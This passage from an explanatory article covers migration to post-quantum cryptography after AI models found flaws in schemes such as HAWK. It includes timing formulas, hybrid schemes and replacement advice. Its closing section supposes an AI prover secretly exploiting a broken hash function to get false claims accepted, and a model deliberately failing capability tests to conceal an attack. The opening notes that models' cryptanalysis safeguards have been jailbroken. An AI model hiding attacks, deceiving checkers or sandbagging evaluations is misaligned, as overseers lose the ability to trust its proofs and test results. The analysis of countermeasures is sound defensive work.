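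Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards aren't based on a hardness assumption, and people have repeatedly jailbroken models with similar protection. So until users replace the weak algorithms, part of the internet's security depends on how hard it is to jailbreak an AI model.

### Replacing an algorithm in time

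Suppose it takes m years to replace an algorithm, and an attack on it becomes practical a years from now. For a signature, the replacement is in time if

m < a

because a forged signature only does harm while someone still accepts the old algorithm. Encryption has to last longer. If messages must stay secret for s years, the condition is

m + s < a

because an adversary can record a message sent on the last day before the switch and wait. With m = 4 and s = 10, signatures are safe if the attack is more than 4 years away, but messages are safe only if it is more than 14 years away. The NSA's notice warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

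The value of m varies widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes an earlier timetable that gave US national security systems until 2035. In June 2026, months before the disclosures, the White House ordered federal agencies to move faster, and Vought (2026) gave them instructions in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

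Official deadlines can be optimistic. Hurst recalls that US agencies had until December 2009 to add signatures to the internet's address system, and that NIST can still find federal domains without them nearly 17 years later. Mythos Preview, by contrast, found the attack on HAWK in 60 hours. Most attacks take longer to find, and a discovery may not be practical to exploit, but defenders need to start preparing before there is an attack.

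Adding a new algorithm also doesn't protect a system that still accepts the old one. Even if a website has a new, secure certificate, an attacker who can forge certificates under the old system can deceive every browser that trusts both. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance therefore tells operators to find and remove several older methods, some of them widely used on websites. The program that checks signed payments for an AI assistant would likewise be open to forgery until it stopped accepting the old signatures. Some devices can't switch the algorithm that verifies their software without a new circuit board, so Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device would make that change.

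A hybrid gives the owner more time by combining two schemes that depend on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break both. For encryption, the two sides agree on a secret with each scheme and mix the two secrets into one key. For signatures, the verifier accepts a message only if both signatures are valid. If each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of a practical break within ten years, and the breaks are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If a break in one gives the other a 50 per cent chance of failing too, the chance that both fail rises to 5 per cent. AI makes such shared failures more likely, because a model that gets better at mathematics may make progress on both problems. CIRG recommends hybrids, systems whose parts users can replace quickly, and more standards based on different kinds of mathematics, even if those standards are less efficient.

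Replacing an algorithm carelessly can do more harm than leaving it alone. Ryan advised people already using the lattice standards to take no immediate action over Anthropic's papers, because a rushed mistake was a greater danger than the new attack. The NSA's advice to hurry doesn't conflict with this, because it was aimed at people who still depend on older algorithms. Both groups benefit from practising the change beforehand. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability to switch algorithms, more than faith in any one of them, as the real measure of readiness.

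An AI safety guarantee can use these methods if the cryptography is outside the model. The payment program could require one lattice signature and one hash-based signature, and its owner could replace either scheme without retraining the assistant. A hospital could do the same for signed scans if its scanners accept updates.

An assumption built into the model itself would be much harder to replace. Suppose researchers one day trained a classifier and proved that finding its adversarial examples was as hard as a particular lattice problem. If someone then found a faster way to solve that problem, the developer would have to train and test a new classifier. If the weights were public, attackers could keep using the method against every copy still in service. Today's chatbots are not built on a hardness assumption, so their developers have no equivalent problem to monitor.

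### When the AI system is the attacker

Replacement also depends on someone reporting the attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, more than a month before publication, and both companies reported the later weaknesses to the government. An AI system that has to prove its work to a weaker checker might find an attack and use it without telling anyone. If the check relies on a hash function, a system that has broken the function can get false claims accepted, and the checker would see only proofs that passed.

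An AI system was unlikely to break a hardness assumption when none could do original cryptanalysis. Anthropic writes that within one year, models went from being unable to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The assumption that a system cannot break a hash function now needs evidence about that particular system, gathered before anyone relies on its proofs. A developer can test this by giving the model a large budget and asking it to attack the function. But the model could fail on purpose to keep an attack secret, or fail only because the instructions were poor.

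The checker can reduce the risk by relying on hardness for as short a time as possible. In a live exchange, the checker can choose a new hash function at random after the prover has committed to its claim, and reject any reply that takes more than a few seconds. The system then has to break that function in seconds instead of preparing an attack for months. This does not help if the system has found a weakness that applies to the whole family of functions. If the proof is saved in a file, the system can keep searching for an attack for as long as anyone will accept the file. The sum-check protocol avoids both problems where it applies, because its soundness depends on random choices that cryptanalysis cannot predict.
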